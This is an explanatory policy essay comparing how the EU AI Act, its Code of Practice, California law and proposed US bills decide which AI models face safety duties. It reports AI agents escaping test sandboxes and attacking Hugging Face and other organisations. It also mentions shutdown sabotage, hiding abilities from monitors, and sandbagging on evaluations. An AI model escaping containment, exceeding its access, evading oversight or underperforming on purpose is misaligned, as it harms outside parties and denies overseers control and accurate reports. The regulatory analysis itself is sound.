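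Raising the threshold would fit the Act's definition, since the Commission says that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level. But a model does not become less dangerous just because other models improve, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. A relative threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it also exempts some models that can still do serious harm.

### Designation by other criteria

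The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria the Commission must consider. Besides parameters, data and compute, they include the types of input and output, the number of tasks the model can do without further training, how readily it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. They also include the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Act calls this the model's "reach", meaning how widely people use it, so a popular chatbot can have a wide reach even without tools.

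These criteria come much closer to the conditions for harm than a FLOP count does. The European Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. However, the Commission first has to notice the model and make a case, and the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. Tools are also hard to treat as a property of a model, since one customer may connect it to a calculator and another to a bank account.

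### What the Code of Practice asks developers to test

The code of practice is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter divides the sources of systemic risk into three groups, which correspond roughly to capability, disposition and reach:

| Source of risk | Entries in the Code | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Hacking, long-term planning, evading oversight, automating AI research, using tools |
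| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment, acting without regard to the law, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools and computing power, scale, level of human oversight, weak security, number of users |

The last group covers more than Stein would measure as reach, including how easily someone could steal the model or remove its safeguards and how many people want to misuse it.

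Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, they have to analyse each risk, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, add safeguards and repeat the analysis.

The Code requires testers to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it. They must give the model tools and scaffolds like those it will have in real products, and guard against it deliberately underperforming. They should have access to versions with the fewest safeguards. They must also attack the safeguards, for example by trying to remove them through further training.

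Developers also agree to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by training compute, compute at the time of use, new affordances such as tools, or access for new users. If a developer made every major new tool a trigger point, the tests would catch changes that the 10²⁵ threshold misses, but the Code leaves that choice to the developer.

The Code also lets each company define its own risk tiers and decide which safeguards each tier requires, much as it does in a frontier safety policy. But those choices are harder to hide under the Code, because the company must justify them to the EU's AI Office, including its estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. If an estimate is wrong, the AI Office can ask the company why, which most readers of a voluntary policy can't do.

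### Enforcement, and the question of tests

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model with independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The regulator can therefore penalise an uncooperative company without first proving that its model is dangerous.

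The first major cases concern tests rather than products. One is OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and the other involves an Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

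Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for such work before release. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". On this view, a prototype that the company never releases isn't a product, even if it breaks into someone else's servers.

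The Commission replies that the duties apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. Its guidelines treat everything a developer later builds from that run as the same model. The guidelines don't bind providers, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The answer could differ between models in the same incident. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the attack was a prototype it never meant to release, which makes the exemption a strong defence. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market in early July, OpenAI could not easily describe that part of the test as pre-release research. Another internal model, which took control of OpenAI's package store on 19 July, belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If the two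 came from the same pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines would treat them as one model.

Stanciuc reports another possible argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would shift attention from what the agents did to whether the company had taken reasonable care beforehand. OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the run continue, which gives the argument some support. But it holds only if the duty to assess risk applies before release.

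The Commission has already relied on its broader reading. Soares notes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The report would be required only if the Act covers testing.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the market, would achieve nothing against a prototype that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and is now using another. He suggests that regulators clarify what else they could demand, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. That restriction would have addressed the route out of OpenAI's sandbox.

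### The United States: two different approaches

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a training compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but well below California's.

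The US federal government has no such numerical threshold. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

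Deciding case by case lets officials respond to an ability that lawmakers didn't anticipate and use classified information about who might exploit it. It also avoids a fixed threshold that developers could design around. But without a published measure, a developer can't know in advance whether its next model will need approval, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have treated two companies alike. If the evidence is secret as well, nobody outside the government can learn whether the 19-day withdrawal prevented any harm.

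### A switch triggered by incidents

A bill introduced in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would act on what a system has done. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and to report any of the following within 15 days of learning of it:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
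- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

The bill's coverage still depends on compute, but compute is measured by its cost. A system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company earns at least $500 million a year from it. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Halving the rent doubles that number, so the threshold in operations rises as hardware gets cheaper. This keeps small developers outside the bill's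 scope, but it also means a model can fall below the threshold without becoming less capable.

None of the four triggers applies to "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the attack on Hugging Face may therefore not count, because it happened during an internal evaluation. The sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, still cited the attack when they announced the bill on 23 July. The mismatch arose because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

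A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, because the draft defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue the opposite. Some exclusion is sensible because testers provoke sabotage and concealment on purpose, and companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report every instance. The bill could exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment, which would protect ordinary testing and still cover an attack on another company.

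Moran has also proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS, it would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight.

### Which trigger for which duty

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank three ways of estimating capability from least to most accurate and costly: training compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations. A law can also use tool access or demonstrated harm as a trigger, although neither measures capability.

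| Trigger | Earliest check | Cost of checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Low, mostly arithmetic and company records | Misses efficient models, heavy use and new tools |
| Test scores | Once there is a model to test | High, with expert staff and access to the model | Poor elicitation, cheating, models that suspect a test |
| Tool access | Before each deployment | Low for one operator, high across all users | Misses access that an agent obtains for itself |
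| Demonstrated harm | After the event | Uncertain, since an investigation can take weeks | Comes too late for the first victims |

Training compute is best used to decide which models to examine more closely. If a compute threshold wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer has to file a notice and run some tests, a modest burden for a company able to train with 10²⁵ operations. Toh and Jain argue that a large training run can be enough to bring a model under the rules, but that a small one should not be enough to exempt it.

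Test scores are a better basis for expensive safeguards because they bear directly on what a model can do, but they are also the easiest trigger to manipulate. A developer that faces costly duties above a certain score has a reason to test its model in ways that don't bring out its full ability, and a regulator can't detect this from the score alone. The EU's power to run its own evaluations is therefore important, but using it requires skilled staff. The Code's chairs recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

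Toh and Jain treat autonomy separately from capability. In their scheme, an agent that works for long periods with authority over outside actions, or that can acquire resources, moves towards the strictest level of access control even if its test scores would put it lower. Such a rule would cover some of the danger that compute and benchmarks miss. It would have to apply to the companies that connect agents to their systems as well as to developers, because developers often don't know what a customer has connected. A count of published tools, such as Stein's, could help a regulator decide where to look, but it wouldn't prove that a particular company had broken the rule.

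Harm is the most convincing evidence of danger, but it is the least useful for prevention. A law can act earlier by requiring companies to report escapes that have not yet done any damage. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed at about that time. If a 15-day reporting rule had covered escapes from tests, OpenAI would have had to file a report by about 10 June, almost four weeks before 7 July, when it began launching the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A report might not have stopped that launch, but it would have brought the decision to officials who had no stake in finishing the test.
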